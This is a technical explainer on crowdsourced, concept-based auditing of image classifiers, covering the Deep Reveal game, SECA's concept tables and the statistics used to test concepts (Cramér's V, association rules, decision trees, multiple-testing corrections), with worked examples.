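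The researchers tried this on VGG-16, which they trained to recognise ten classes, including churches, parachutes and tench. They took five correctly classified pictures per class and analysed the last nine convolutional layers. After they removed minor channels and groups, the remaining maps carried 65% to 78% of the total weight, depending on the layer. In the final layer, 15% of the channels accounted for 78% of the weight. The 50 pictures produced 1,954 cluster maps, about 39 per picture, compared with one per picture in SECA. Most of the extra work comes from covering nine layers, since the final layer alone averaged 3.3 maps per picture.

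People labelled the maps by playing *Deep Reveal*, an online game. A player sees only the highlighted part of a photograph and guesses its class from a random selection of the ten classes. A player who can't tell may uncover more of the picture, up to five times, and after that may give up. After guessing, players type the features that helped them recognise the class. Players score fewer points the more they uncover, and a leaderboard encourages them to compete. The researchers mixed in test images to identify careless players. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-Based XAI Methods* used a similar game in 2021, but to compare attribution methods by how many pixels people needed to recognise the picture. *Deep Reveal* uses the guess mainly to make players look closely before they write.

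The 210 players, mostly computer engineering students, could write in Italian or English. Software translated the Italian, corrected errors and merged words with similar meanings. It then scored each label for each cluster map. The score is the number of times players gave the label, minus 0.1 for each hint those players used. If three players write "steeple" after zero, one and two hints, the label scores 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. A label given only by players who guessed the wrong class gets a quarter of the normal score. When two cluster maps in the same layer have the same top label, the software merges the maps and adds their weights.

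Each photograph produces a chart with a column for each layer, showing the cluster maps with their weights and top three labels. For a picture of a church, the steeple had the largest weight in the final layer, followed by a cross and the roof. The maps in earlier layers emphasised the outlines of the same features.

### From single pictures to a class

To explain a class, Bianchi and colleagues collect the top labels from all its pictures at a chosen layer. A label's weight is the average weight of the cluster maps in which it ranked first. For "tench" in the final layer, the important labels included "eye" and "person". They tested the five leading labels with TCAV, using 20 to 30 example images for each. All five had high, statistically significant scores, with "eye" slightly lower than the others. They take "person" as a sign that the network had slightly overfitted, presumably because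 anglers hold up the tench they catch.

The TCAV result is useful because it doesn't depend on the players' labels for the same maps, although it tests only labels that already ranked highest. The class weights are rough because the average doesn't account for how often a label occurs. A label that came top in one picture with a weight of 0.6 would rank above one that came top in all five with a weight of 0.4. SECA has the opposite weakness, since its table counts how often people named each concept but doesn't measure how strongly the network responded to it. SECA also compares classes, whereas the weights for "tench" come only from tench pictures and don't show whether "eye" distinguishes a tench from a spaniel, another of the ten classes. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that "eye" may have had a lower TCAV score because both animals have eyes.

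In a survey, 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI, evaluated the charts for single pictures. They saw four explanations from each of several methods and rated them from 1 to 7. The new charts scored 5.82 for informativeness, compared with 5.02 for Grad-CAM and about 4 for LIME and SHAP, two other attribution methods. A simplified version with only the final layer and one label per map scored 5.41. Both scores were significantly higher than those of the existing methods. Neither version differed significantly from Grad-CAM on understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction.

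People felt better informed by maps with words on them. They didn't have to predict what the network would do or find a fault in it, so the survey didn't test whether they understood it better. Such a test is worth running because the workers in Kim and colleagues' study were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### How knowing the class changes a label

Bianchi and colleagues give the soccer field as an example but don't measure how often this happens. A study could measure it by giving the same maps to two groups of workers, one with the full photograph and one with only the highlighted part. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how many of SECA's labels the full photograph influenced. For example, a worker who knows that the vehicle is an ambulance might well call a blurred red patch a "cross".

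Hiding the picture prevents that, but the guessing game makes players think about the class again. They have to write down what helped them guess, which may not be what the map highlights. In the church example, one cluster map from a late layer mainly covers sky, yet its labels include "steeple" and "cross". Players couldn't recognise a church from the sky, so they named parts that would identify one. This error is especially misleading for an auditor who suspects that a classifier recognises ambulances by the blue sky, because the labels would name parts of the ambulance instead of the sky.

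The scoring rules probably make this worse. A player who uncovers more of the picture may name something outside the highlighted region, and that label still counts for half a point after all five hints. The rules can also penalize an accurate label when the player guesses the wrong class. Suppose a map highlights only the grass in a photograph of a tench. Players might reasonably guess "English springer", a spaniel, and correctly write "grass". If nobody who guessed the class correctly also writes "grass", the label loses three quarters of its score. People can seldom identify a class from its background, so a method that rewards correct guesses tends to undervalue backgrounds, even though shortcuts often lie there.

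For pictures that the network gets wrong, which they haven't yet studied, Bianchi and colleagues suggest instead keeping only the labels from players who made the same mistake as the network. This makes sense because the same thing may have misled those players. For an audit of backgrounds, though, it seems simpler to drop the guessing. Workers could see only the highlighted part and name it, uncovering more of the photograph if they can't recognise it. This would keep the advantage of the mask without asking anyone to think about classes, although the task would be duller and might need paid workers again.

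### When to use experts

Some players of *Deep Reveal* complained that they didn't know the names of some features. Bianchi and colleagues recommend including people who know the subject, because the explanations may otherwise be too simple. They also warn that relying too much on experts can make the network seem more specific than it is. An ornithologist might write "supercilium", the stripe above a bird's eye, when the network responds to any pale line on a dark background.

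Two student projects that applied SECA's annotation task to birds suggest that lay people can do much of this work with some help. In *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, Zeng (2021) tested birdwatchers with little or no expertise on photographs in which the regions were already boxed. On average, more than 93% of their annotations were correct, and the most common answer to each task was always correct. But the birdwatchers did not have to find the regions themselves, which SECA's workers had rated among the harder steps, and they may have taken more care than people who do such tasks for money.

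Data Science Central's *Interpreting Image Classification Models via Crowdsourcing* reports on the other project, in which five students at Delft University of Technology compared ways of preparing paid workers. Some workers first had to reach 70% accuracy in a set of training tasks. Others got a picture naming the parts of a bird, along with suggested words and checkboxes for colours. With either kind of help, annotators wrote more accurate descriptions and covered more of the highlighted regions. But with the plain interface, trained workers used a smaller variety of adjectives than untrained ones. The results are tentative, because the students had few participants in the tasks that required training and couldn't assign a separate group to each condition. The loss of variety would matter in an audit, because a worker who has learned to tick "brown" may not mention that the photograph is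 blurred.

Experts are needed when lay people can't see or describe the difference between two classes, as with the kit foxes and red foxes on which attribution maps failed to help. A labelled diagram of body parts won't help someone who doesn't know which detail of the ear to look at. Lay workers could still draw the boxes and name whatever they recognise, leaving the rest to a specialist. The auditor can also check whether the specialist's distinctions matter to the classifier. If "dorsal fin" and "pectoral fin" are equally typical of sharks, for instance, there is little reason to report more than "fin".

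## From free-text labels to a table of images

Because SECA's workers choose their own words, three people looking at the same patch on an ambulance may write "Cross", "cros" and "emblem". Counting exact words would produce three rare concepts instead of one common one, so SECA reconciles the words before filling in the concept table.

### Merging words for the same thing

Software corrects spelling, strips stray spaces and converts everything to lower case, so "Cross" and "cros" both become "cross". The spell-checker could wrongly change specialist words, which SECA's instructions encouraged workers to look up. If its dictionary lacks "tench", for example, it could change the word to "bench" or "trench".

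To match "emblem" with "cross", the software compares meanings using word embeddings, which lie close together for words with similar uses. Balayn and colleagues took theirs from FastText, a ready-made collection. The k-means algorithm then sorts the terms into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns every term to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its terms, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The term closest to the centre of a cluster becomes that cluster's label. A two-word term such as "front light" goes into a "super cluster" that combines the clusters for "front" and "light".

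The user has to choose k. Balayn and colleagues compared different values by the silhouette score, which for each term is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the term's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, so a negative score means that the term would fit better elsewhere. They looked for a k that gave no negative scores and similar scores across clusters, and settled on 125 for the crowd's labels.

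Most of the clusters made sense. The software merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". But it put a lobster's antenna with words for network equipment, because the embedding gives "antenna" the same position whatever the picture shows. It merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which matters only to an auditor who needs that much detail. It also put "human" in a cluster with "animal" and "boy", "man" and "woman" in another, so the heads in the tench pictures ended up in two groups. Balayn and colleagues call the clustering satisfactory but did not count the bad clusters.

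The choice of k also limits how detailed the audit can be. With few clusters, "emblem" and "cross" share a column and "stripe" may join them, while with many clusters even "tooth" and "teeth" could get separate columns. Choosing k by silhouette score bases it on how people use words, which has no particular connection to what the classifier distinguishes.

Merging opposites is a more serious hazard and could hide a classifier's main cue. People use "long" and "short" in much the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close, though Balayn and colleagues report no such merger. Soilis's (2020) master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, presents an earlier version of SECA and examines a network that labels pedestrians "female" or "male". In one sample, annotators named long hair in 51% of the female images and 5% of the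 male ones. In another sample, they wrote "short" for 9% of the female images and 70% of the male ones. Each concept had a typicality score of at least 0.5. If the software merged the two, the merged column would contain a 1 for roughly 60% of the female images and 75% of the male ones, and the score would drop to about 0.16.

Soilis avoided clustering and let the user merge words by hand, for example by mapping "cap" to "hat". This was practical because trained annotators had agreed on most of their words beforehand. A crowd produces too many variants to merge by hand, so SECA uses software, as Bianchi and colleagues do with the labels from their guessing game. But a person could still read through 125 clusters in about an hour, which adds little to the 42 hours of annotation, and would notice the antenna at once. Balayn and colleagues suggest another remedy for future work: controlling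 the vocabulary during annotation.

### The concept table

Suppose that annotators have named the following things in the highlighted regions of three invented pictures:

- Image 1, which the classifier labels "ambulance": an orange cross.
- Image 2, also "ambulance": a blue cross and an orange stripe.
- Image 3, "moving van": orange lettering.

SECA creates a column for each entity type, each attribute and each combination of the two that occurs in an annotation. Some of the columns would look like this:

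| Image | Predicted label | cross | stripe | orange | orange-cross | orange-stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambulance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ambulance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | moving van | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor can now use the table to check three things. The "cross" column shows whether a cross of any colour goes with the label "ambulance", and in these three rows it does. The "orange-cross" column shows whether orange crosses go with the label more closely, and they don't, because the second ambulance has a blue one. The "orange" column helps check whether the classifier has learned to detect only the colour orange, which here is just as common in the van. Three images are too few to prove anything, but the same comparisons work with 300.

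The pairs need their own columns because the separate colour and object columns don't record which colour belongs to which object. Image 2 has a 1 for "cross" and a 1 for "orange", so a query for "cross AND orange" would select it, although its cross is blue.

The predicted label is the one the classifier gave, whether or not it was correct. If the classifier mistakes a van for an ambulance, the concepts labelled in that image count towards "ambulance", as they should in a study of the classifier's behaviour.

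Combinations make the table grow quickly. For the pedestrian network, Soilis obtained 1,265 possible queries from single concepts, pairs and combinations of two. Allowing NOT raised the number to 3,932.

### What a zero means

A 1 means that someone recognised the concept in a highlighted region, but a 0 can have several causes. For example, the van in image 3 has a 0 under "stripe". The van may have no stripe, or it may have one that the attribution map didn't highlight. The map may also have highlighted a stripe that nobody named, since few of SECA's workers covered all the highlighted areas. Or a worker may have written "band", and the software may have put that word in another cluster.

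The rule for combining several people's answers also affects the zeros. Soilis proposed entering a 1 only if at least half the workers named the concept, but did not test this rule, because a single person annotated each set of images. Balayn and colleagues used three workers to collect as many different concepts as possible, so SECA seems to enter a 1 if any of them named the concept. Suppose each worker has a 40% chance of naming a highlighted stripe, independently of the others. At least one of the three will name it in 78% of the pictures, but two or more, as Soilis's rule requires, in only 35%, so that rule would produce three times as many false zeros. It would also remove most of the false 1s. If each worker has a 5% chance of writing "stripe" where there is none, accepting any worker's answer gives a false 1 in 14% of those pictures, and Soilis's rule does so in less than 1%.

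Whether a false zero matters depends on the auditor's question. If the auditor asks whether the classifier used the stripe, and the map is right, 0 is the correct entry for a stripe the classifier ignored. But a query with NOT is usually about what is in the picture. For example, to find out whether the classifier takes the absence of a stripe as a sign of a van, the auditor wants to select vehicles that have no stripe.

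Suppose 100 pictures are labelled "ambulance" and 100 are labelled "moving van". Stripes are visible on 80 of the ambulances and 5 of the vans. The maps fail to highlight the stripe on 15 ambulances, and the workers overlook it on another 10, so the table has a 1 for 55 ambulances and 5 vans. "NOT stripe" then selects 95 vans, none of which have stripes, and 45 ambulances, 25 of which do. The auditor would think that the classifier recognised 45 ambulances without using a stripe, but the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 45, depending on how many of the 25 missed stripes it used.

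A high score for "NOT stripe" also adds no evidence to a high score for "stripe". Swapping the ones and zeros in a column leaves Cramér's V unchanged, so the two queries always get the same score, one for the ambulance and the other for the van. NOT becomes informative in combinations such as "cross AND NOT stripe", which select a new set of rows, but in these queries a false zero puts a picture in the wrong group.

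One of Soilis's experiments shows how such zeros arise. Soilis wrote a date on every female image and a date and time on every male image, and trained a network on them. Both classes showed the day, so in a table of everything visible, the "day" column would contain only ones and have no association with either label. In the actual table, the column scored 0.24 because the maps often failed to highlight the date in the female images. "NOT hour" scored 0.93.

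In those female images, the maps seemed to highlight the place where the time would have been. The network had apparently learned to detect whether anything was written there, so "NOT hour" was a good description of its behaviour. But an annotator could only name whatever was visible in that place. The researchers knew that a 0 under "hour" meant the hour was absent because they had written the text themselves. In an ordinary audit, someone would have to look at the images again to find out.

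For each concept in a NOT query, workers could quickly say whether it appears anywhere in the photograph, without a map or drawing boxes. A second column with these answers would separate real absences from the other zeros. SECA limits the number of such queries by creating NOT columns only for concepts already significantly associated with a label. Soilis similarly advises using NOT only where absence matters, after finding that many of the results, such as "NOT hair AND NOT road", were of little use.

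### Yes or no instead of a weight

A 1 in the table doesn't record how strongly the map highlighted the concept. Balayn and colleagues leave weighted entries to future work, although Soilis, one of those colleagues, had already tried them in the thesis. Soilis filled each cell with the average map score inside the annotator's box, averaged the two scores for a combination of two concepts, and replaced Cramér's V with a correlation coefficient. Soilis then compared the ten highest-ranked concepts from the weighted and unweighted tables for three tasks, each with 300 annotated images.

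For the pedestrians, both tables listed the same ten concepts in the same order. For ambulances and vans, and for lobsters and sharks, the tables shared seven of the ten concepts but ranked them differently.

The averages in the thesis help to explain this. For long hair, the average score over all images, zeros included, was 0.235 for the female images and 0.022 for the male ones. Annotators named long hair in 51% and 5% of these images, and dividing by those shares gives an average brightness of about 0.45 for both classes. Weighting by brightness therefore added nothing to the count. Annotators named a window together with the vehicle's side in 61% of the ambulances and 31% of the vans, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.29. But the average brightness, calculated the same way, was 0.064 for the ambulances and 0.087 for the vans. The greater brightness in the vans offset much of the difference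 in frequency, and the weighted correlation, 0.10, was not significant. An auditor would therefore report this combination from the unweighted table but not from the weighted one.

Soilis concludes that weights make the results more reliable when the maps are noisy. But the comparison shows only that the two tables differ, since nobody knew which concepts these networks used. Weights also depend on how people draw the boxes. A loose rectangle includes dark corners that lower its average, and Soilis notes that small boxes reach high averages more easily. A flash light in a tight box could therefore outrank a long stripe that contributed more in total. Since crowd workers often draw imprecise boxes, a plain yes or no seems safer for them.

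### How much detail the labels need

Balayn and colleagues also tested how the labels' level of detail affects what an auditor can learn. They used the classifier for lobsters, sharks and tench, and the same three levels as in their comparison with the crowd. The coarsest, E1, has only the animal's name and "background". E2 adds body parts, such as claw and head, and broad background categories. E3 names the background objects individually and uses more precise words for the animal where possible. The numbers below are typicality scores.

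| Level | Some of the concepts found |
|---|---|
| E1 | lobster 0.95, tench 0.92, shark 0.83, green background 0.78, light grey background 0.74 |
| E2 | tench body 0.89, lobster claw 0.85, blue water 0.75, beige human body part 0.63, food 0.46 |
| E3 | tench body 0.90, lobster claw 0.83, water 0.70, face 0.65, grass 0.58, trees 0.47, plate 0.35 |

E1 shows that the classifier uses both the animals and their surroundings. It doesn't show whether using the surroundings is a problem, since a shark's background might reasonably be water, or what to change in the training data. High scores for the animals are also easy to get. The classifier labels most lobster pictures correctly, so "lobster" will score highly whenever the maps highlight the animal at all, and even a blob in the middle of each picture would often cover it.

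At E2 the auditor learns that food is associated with lobsters and human body parts with tench. At E3 the auditor also learns that the face is the body part most closely associated with tench, and that the shirt is the most closely associated piece of clothing. A developer could use this to collect pictures of tench without anglers. Balayn and colleagues consider E2 sufficient for checking a model's general behaviour and recommend E3 for correcting it.

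The level of detail in the attributes mattered much less. Merging the colours into seven main ones, or into light and dark, did not change the conclusions. The researchers suspect that people can easily name only a limited range of colours, and suggest using software to read finer shades from the pixels.

Finer labels get lower scores because each one covers fewer pictures, even though the classifier's use of the labeled feature is the same. In Soilis's data, annotators named a lobster's claw in 80% of the lobster pictures and in none of the others, which gave a score of 0.85. "Brown lobster claw" covered 21% and scored 0.39. "Spotted lobster claw" covered 4% and scored 0.17, below the 0.2 threshold at which Balayn and colleagues begin to suspect noise.

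Balayn and colleagues therefore advise auditors who use the finest labels to join related concepts with OR when they want an overview. An OR column has a 1 wherever at least one of its concepts does. At the medium level, the separate shark concepts scored about 0.65 or less. Joined with OR, they scored 0.83, higher than the 0.74 reported for the background concepts. If the three classes are equally large and nobody names a shark part in the other pictures, a score of 0.65 means that annotators named the part in about 52% of the shark pictures, and 0.83 means that they named at least one part in about 77%.

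The separate scores had understated the shark relative to the water, because the annotators divided the animal into several parts but had one word for the water. Balayn and colleagues take the joined score as a sign that the classifier may be behaving correctly. That is a fair reading of how often the maps highlight the shark, but the score doesn't show which cue the classifier would follow if the two conflicted, as in a picture of a shark on the deck of a boat.

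Joining columns with OR also combines their errors. If five columns each contain a false 1 in 5% of the rows, and the errors are independent, the joined column contains a false 1 in about 23% of the rows. This is often acceptable for a query about absence, because "NOT (stripe OR band OR line)" excludes a striped ambulance whichever of the three words the worker chose.

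## Answering questions about a class

Once the concept table is complete, an auditor can answer a question by choosing the relevant columns and measuring how strongly they are associated with the classifier's predicted labels. Suppose a classifier labelled 150 images "ambulance" and 150 "moving van", and annotators named a flash light in the highlighted regions of 90 of the ambulance images and 15 of the van images.

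### Testing one concept

The counts fill four cells:

| | Ambulance | Van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash light | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| No flash light | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

SECA first applies the chi-square test of independence, which compares these counts with those to expect if flash lights had nothing to do with the label. The expected count for a cell is

E = (row total × column total) / N,

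where N is the number of images. For flash lights this gives 105 × 150 / 300 = 52.5 images per label, and for their absence 97.5. Each observed count O differs from its expected count by 37.5, so the test statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 2 · 37.5²/52.5 + 2 · 37.5²/97.5 ≈ 82.4.

With two labels, χ² exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of samples if the concept and the label are unrelated. SECA keeps concepts whose χ² is above that threshold (p < 0.05), and the value for "flash light" is well above it.

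Passing the test doesn't mean that the association is strong. χ² grows in proportion to the number of images, so 3,000 images with the same shares would give 824. Cramér's V, SECA's usual typicality score, removes this effect:

V = √( χ² / (N · min(r − 1, c − 1)) ),

where r is the number of labels and c the number of values a column can take. A concept column holds only ones and zeros, so c is 2, the minimum is 1, and V = √(82.4 / 300) ≈ 0.52. *DXSP*, a study of gestures in persuasion, uses a common convention in which 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. These names have no special meaning for image classifiers, but they give a rough sense of scale.

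With 300 images and two labels, any V above about 0.11 is statistically significant. Balayn and colleagues suspect that values below 0.2 are noise, so their cutoff is much stricter than the significance test. They also found that SECA recovers nearly all concepts with a V above 0.2 from 300 images, and those above 0.4 from 100.

The test is unreliable for rare concepts. According to a rule that *Decisions of Greek Courts Securing the Right of Parent–Child Communication* applies to court rulings, at least 80% of the cells should have an expected count of 5 or more, and none should fall below 1. In a table of four cells, at least 80% means all four, so annotators must have named the concept in at least ten of the 300 images. Soilis lists red hair, which annotators named in 4% of the female images and none of the male ones. With 150 images per class, that would be six images and an expected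 count of 3 in each class. Fisher's exact test suits such concepts better because it calculates the exact probability instead of approximating it.

### Why V needs the frequencies beside it

Suppose that annotators also named a wheel in 100 of the ambulance images and 100 of the van images. The expected count is 100 for each label, so χ² and V are both 0. The classifier may still use wheels to recognise both kinds of vehicle, even though they don't help it tell ambulances from vans. An auditor who looked only at V would miss this possibility and conclude that the classifier ignores wheels.

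SECA therefore also reports how often each concept appears in each class. In this example, the frequencies are 67% in both classes for wheels, and 60% and 10% for flash lights. In Soilis's data, annotators similarly named a tyre in 64% of the ambulance images and 61% of the van images, which gave a V of 0.02. When wheels are frequent in both classes, the network may be using them, or the attribution maps may be highlighting them only because they have strong outlines.

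The frequencies also show the direction of the association, which V does not. With three or more labels, a high V doesn't show which label stands out.

V depends on which classes the auditor compares. If the 150 vans had been fire engines, and annotators had named a flash light in 90 of those too, V for "flash light" would have dropped from 0.52 to 0. If the vans had been speedboats without wheels, V for "wheel" would have risen from 0 to 0.71. Neither change affects the ambulance images or how the network treats them. Soilis makes this point when comparing SECA with ACE, the method that groups image segments automatically. SECA's statistics showed what distinguished an ambulance from a moving van, while ACE was meant to find what made an image an ambulance among the 1,000 classes the network could predict. Soilis suggests that sorting concepts by their frequency in one class would bring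 SECA closer to ACE's purpose. The sorted list would include wheels, but also anything else the maps highlight in every kind of picture.

Even with the same two classes, V depends on the proportion of images the classifier assigns to each. If the classifier had labelled 30 images "ambulance" and 270 "moving van", with flash lights still in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, V would be 0.42 instead of 0.52. Auditors who compare scores between two tables should check that the mix of predicted labels is similar.

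### A validation question

To find out whether the classifier relies on the cross and the flash light or on the blue sky, the auditor runs two queries, "cross AND flash light" and "blue-sky". The table already has a column for "blue-sky". If it has none for "cross AND flash light", the software adds one, with a 1 in each row that has a 1 for both concepts, and tests it like any other column.

Suppose the counts are as follows:

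| Query | Ambulance | Van | χ² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flash light | 90 | 15 | 82.4 | 0.52 |
| cross | 75 | 6 | 80.5 | 0.52 |
| cross AND flash light | 60 | 0 | 75.0 | 0.50 |
| cross OR flash light | 105 | 21 | 96.6 | 0.57 |
| blue-sky | 48 | 42 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| wheel | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The cross and the flash light are associated with "ambulance", while blue sky has no significant association with either label. The classifier may still use the sky, either for both classes, as with the wheels, or in a way the maps missed. The sample also doesn't rule out a difference between the classes. The observed difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points higher for vans to 14 points higher for ambulances.

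The scores don't show whether the classifier needs the cross and the light together. "Cross AND flash light" has a slightly lower V than either concept alone because it covers fewer ambulances, although it never occurs in a van. To answer that question, the auditor should divide the images into four groups:

| Concepts named | Ambulance | Van | Share labelled "ambulance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 0 | 100% |
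| Flash light only | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Cross only | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| Neither | 45 | 129 | 26% |

Here each concept occurs with "ambulance" even without the other, and the two together always do. If the classifier required both, the shares for "flash light only" and "cross only" should be close to the share for "neither".

NOT columns work the same way. "Flash light AND NOT cross" selects the second group, with 30 ambulances and 15 vans, and has a V of 0.14. "NOT flash light" selects 60 ambulances and 135 vans, and its V is again 0.52, this time for "moving van".

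### An exploration question

For an exploration question, the developer has no particular column in mind, so SECA tests them all. It keeps the significant ones, adds their negations and the AND combinations of each pair, and tests the new columns. The developer gets a list of concepts, each with a predicted label and a typicality score, sorted by score. SECA doesn't create OR columns automatically, so "cross OR flash light" in the example would appear only if somebody asked for it.

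The list tends to fill up with combinations that score well because of only one of their concepts. Suppose the classifier uses flash lights regardless of wheels, and annotators named a wheel in two thirds of the pictures with a flash light. "Flash light AND wheel" then covers 60 ambulances and 10 vans and has a V of 0.39. Of these images, 86% are ambulances, the same share as for "flash light" alone, so the combination is not a discovery about wheels. In Soilis's ambulance results, "stripe" scored 0.49, "stripe AND tire" 0.38, and "tire" 0.02. The simplest check is whether adding the second concept changes the share of matching images that have the label in question.

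Testing pairs only when both concepts are significant has the opposite weakness, since it can miss concepts that are informative only in combination. Suppose the classifier labels a vehicle "ambulance" if it has both a cross and a light or neither, and "moving van" if it has exactly one. If 75 ambulances have both and 75 have neither, while 75 vans have only a cross and 75 have only a light, each concept occurs in half the images of each class and has a V of 0. The pair has a V of 0.58, but this method would never test it because neither concept is significant alone. Balayn and colleagues planted and found a cue of this kind, made from a city name and a time, so they presumably tested some pairs whose parts were not significant, as Soilis did.

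### Association rules

Rule mining extends the search to combinations of three or more concepts. It comes from the analysis of shopping baskets, where a typical rule is that 90% of customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk. In SECA, the left side of a rule is one or more concepts and the right side is a predicted label, as in "flash light → ambulance". Three numbers describe the rule:

- Support is the share of all images that have both the concept and the label: 90 / 300 = 0.30.
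- Confidence is the share of images with the concept that have the label: 90 / 105 ≈ 0.857.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the label's share of all images: 0.857 / 0.5 ≈ 1.71.

A lift of 1.71 means that an image with a highlighted flash light is 1.71 times as likely to have the label "ambulance" as an image picked at random. For "wheel → ambulance", the confidence is 0.5 and the lift is 1, so a highlighted wheel doesn't make the label any more likely. "NOT flash light → moving van" has a confidence of 135 / 195 ≈ 0.69 and a lift of 1.38. The two flash-light rules both have a V of 0.52, but a highlighted flash light is a better sign of an ambulance than its absence is of a moving van.

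SECA uses lift as the typicality score for rules. Soilis prefers it to confidence because confidence doesn't adjust for how common the label is. If 80% of the images were ambulances and wheels were equally common in both classes, "wheel → ambulance" would have a confidence of 0.8 but a lift of only 1. But lift can exaggerate the importance of a rule for a rare label. In the earlier variation with 30 ambulances and 270 vans, "flash light → ambulance" has a lift of 4, although its confidence is only 0.4 and V has fallen to 0.42.

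Lift also has a maximum, equal to 1 divided by the label's share of the images. In the balanced example it is 2, and any concept that occurs only in ambulance images reaches it, even a stretcher in a single picture. "Stretcher" would rank above "flash light" and level with "cross AND flash light", which covers 60 images. Soilis found this problem with the classifier for lobsters, sharks and tench, where the 20 highest-ranked rules all had a lift of 3.19, although one covered 10% of the images and another 25%. In another test, with dates written on the pictures, annotators had named a white year in 74 female images and, by mistake, in one male image. That error lowered the lift from 2 to 1.97 and moved the white year, one of the network's main cues, down to eleventh place.

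A minimum support removes rules that rest on only a few images. When Soilis required a support of 0.2, nine of the ten highest-ranked rules for the fish classifier matched the concepts with the highest V. The right minimum depends on the number of classes. With 300 images, a support of 0.2 means 60 images, which is 40% of a class with two equal classes and 60% with three. With ten equal classes, no rule could have a support above 0.1. A high minimum can also exclude informative rules. Balayn and colleagues found that the rule combining a tench's head, body and fin had a top lift score but appeared only when they set the minimum below 0.2.

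The minimum also makes the search manageable, because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. In the example, "blue-sky" and "ambulance" occur together in 48 images, fewer than the required 60, so the Apriori algorithm doesn't need to count any longer rule that contains both, such as "blue-sky AND cross AND wheel → ambulance". It builds pairs from the remaining concepts, triples from the remaining pairs, and so on.

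A rule can have high confidence and still explain only some of the predictions. "Cross AND flash light → ambulance" is correct for all 60 images it covers, but the classifier also labelled 90 images "ambulance" that the rule doesn't cover. The auditor can't tell from this rule what those 90 images have in common.

### Decision trees

A decision tree predicts the classifier's label through a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. To choose the first question, the software tries every column and picks the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group (with replacement) have different labels. For all 300 images it is 0.5. Splitting them by "flash light" gives a group of 105 with an impurity of 0.245 and a group of 195 with 0.426. Their weighted average is

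(105 · 0.245 + 195 · 0.426) / 300 ≈ 0.363,

so the split reduces the impurity by 0.137. With two labels and columns of ones and zeros, the reduction always equals 2pq · V², where p and q are the shares of the two labels. The first question therefore comes from the column with the highest V, and the tree adds new information only from the second question on.

If both groups are then split by whether the image has a cross, the tree has four endpoints, which are the same four groups as in the validation example. It predicts "ambulance" for the three groups with a flash light, a cross or both, and "moving van" for the group with neither. These predictions match the classifier's labels in 234 of the 300 images (78%), compared with 75% when the tree uses only the flash light. Each path through the tree is a rule that can combine presence and absence, such as a flash light but no cross. SECA scores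 each rule by its accuracy and by how many images it covers.

Trees can understate cues that duplicate each other. If almost every image without a yellow date has a white one, a question about white adds nothing after a question about yellow. In one of Soilis's planted tests, the tree gave "yellow" an importance of 0.92 and "white" only 0.051, although each colour marked one of the classes. The list of V scores included both colours.

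Overfitting is a bigger problem. A tree overfits when it learns chance patterns in the sample that would not recur in new images. The pedestrian table has 300 rows and 78 columns of entity types and attributes. Five levels of questions can divide the images into 32 groups, averaging fewer than ten images each, and at every level the software searches all the columns for the best split.

Suppose a group has ten images of each label, and all 78 columns are unrelated to the label and to each other, each with a 1 in ten of the 20 images. The chance that a given column's 1s split 8 to 2 or more unevenly between the labels, which corresponds to a V of at least 0.6, is only 2.3%. But the chance that at least one of the 78 columns does so is about 84%. Deep in a tree, an unrelated concept can therefore easily look better than the flash light does in the full table.

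Balayn and colleagues saw signs of this in the pedestrian tree, where background objects in the lower levels seemed as important as ears and necks. They advise taking single concepts only from the first levels and keeping only rules with high accuracy, while considering how many images each rule covers. One such rule predicts "male" if the annotators named no long hair, ear, background, black or road. It was correct for 24 of 25 images (96%). The rule may describe a real pattern, but it depends entirely on what annotators did not name, and they may have overlooked some of those things. Soilis suggests using the lower branches to look for unusual cases of bias, and gives the example of a branch that includes a road and predicts "female". That branch contains four images, too few to support the hypothesis it suggests.

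An auditor who wants to use a tree should limit its depth, require perhaps 20 images in each final group, and check its accuracy on images not used to build it. Soilis left out the columns for pairs, such as "long-hair", because they would have increased the total from 78 to 273. Soilis concluded that trees don't suit this kind of table well, and used statistical tests for the remaining experiments.

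### Chance findings

The chi-square test has a similar problem when SECA applies it to thousands of columns. An auditor can form 78 · 77 / 2 = 3,003 pairs from 78 concepts. If no pair had a real association with the label, about 5% of them, or 150, would still have p < 0.05. If the tests were independent, the number would usually be within about 25 of 150. But each concept belongs to 77 pairs, so one accidental association can make many pairs significant at once. The average is still about 150, but a particular audit may produce far more or far fewer.

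The cut-off at V = 0.2 removes most chance findings when the sample is large enough. With 300 images and two labels, a V of 0.2 corresponds to χ² = 12 and a p-value of about 0.0005, so one or two of the 3,003 pairs would pass by chance. With 100 images, the same V corresponds to p ≈ 0.046, and about 137 would pass. An auditor who annotates fewer images should therefore raise the cut-off.

A formal correction adjusts to the sample size. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. For 3,003 pairs, it requires p < 0.000017, or a V of about 0.25 with 300 images. This is strict for exploration, where some false leads do little harm, but it suits a validation study with a few questions chosen in advance. For four questions, the threshold is p < 0.0125.

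For exploration, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually more useful, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The software sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that satisfies

p_k ≤ (k / m) · 0.05.

It reports that concept and all those before it. If 200 pairs pass, on average no more than about ten should be false. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but overlapping pairs may not always meet its conditions.

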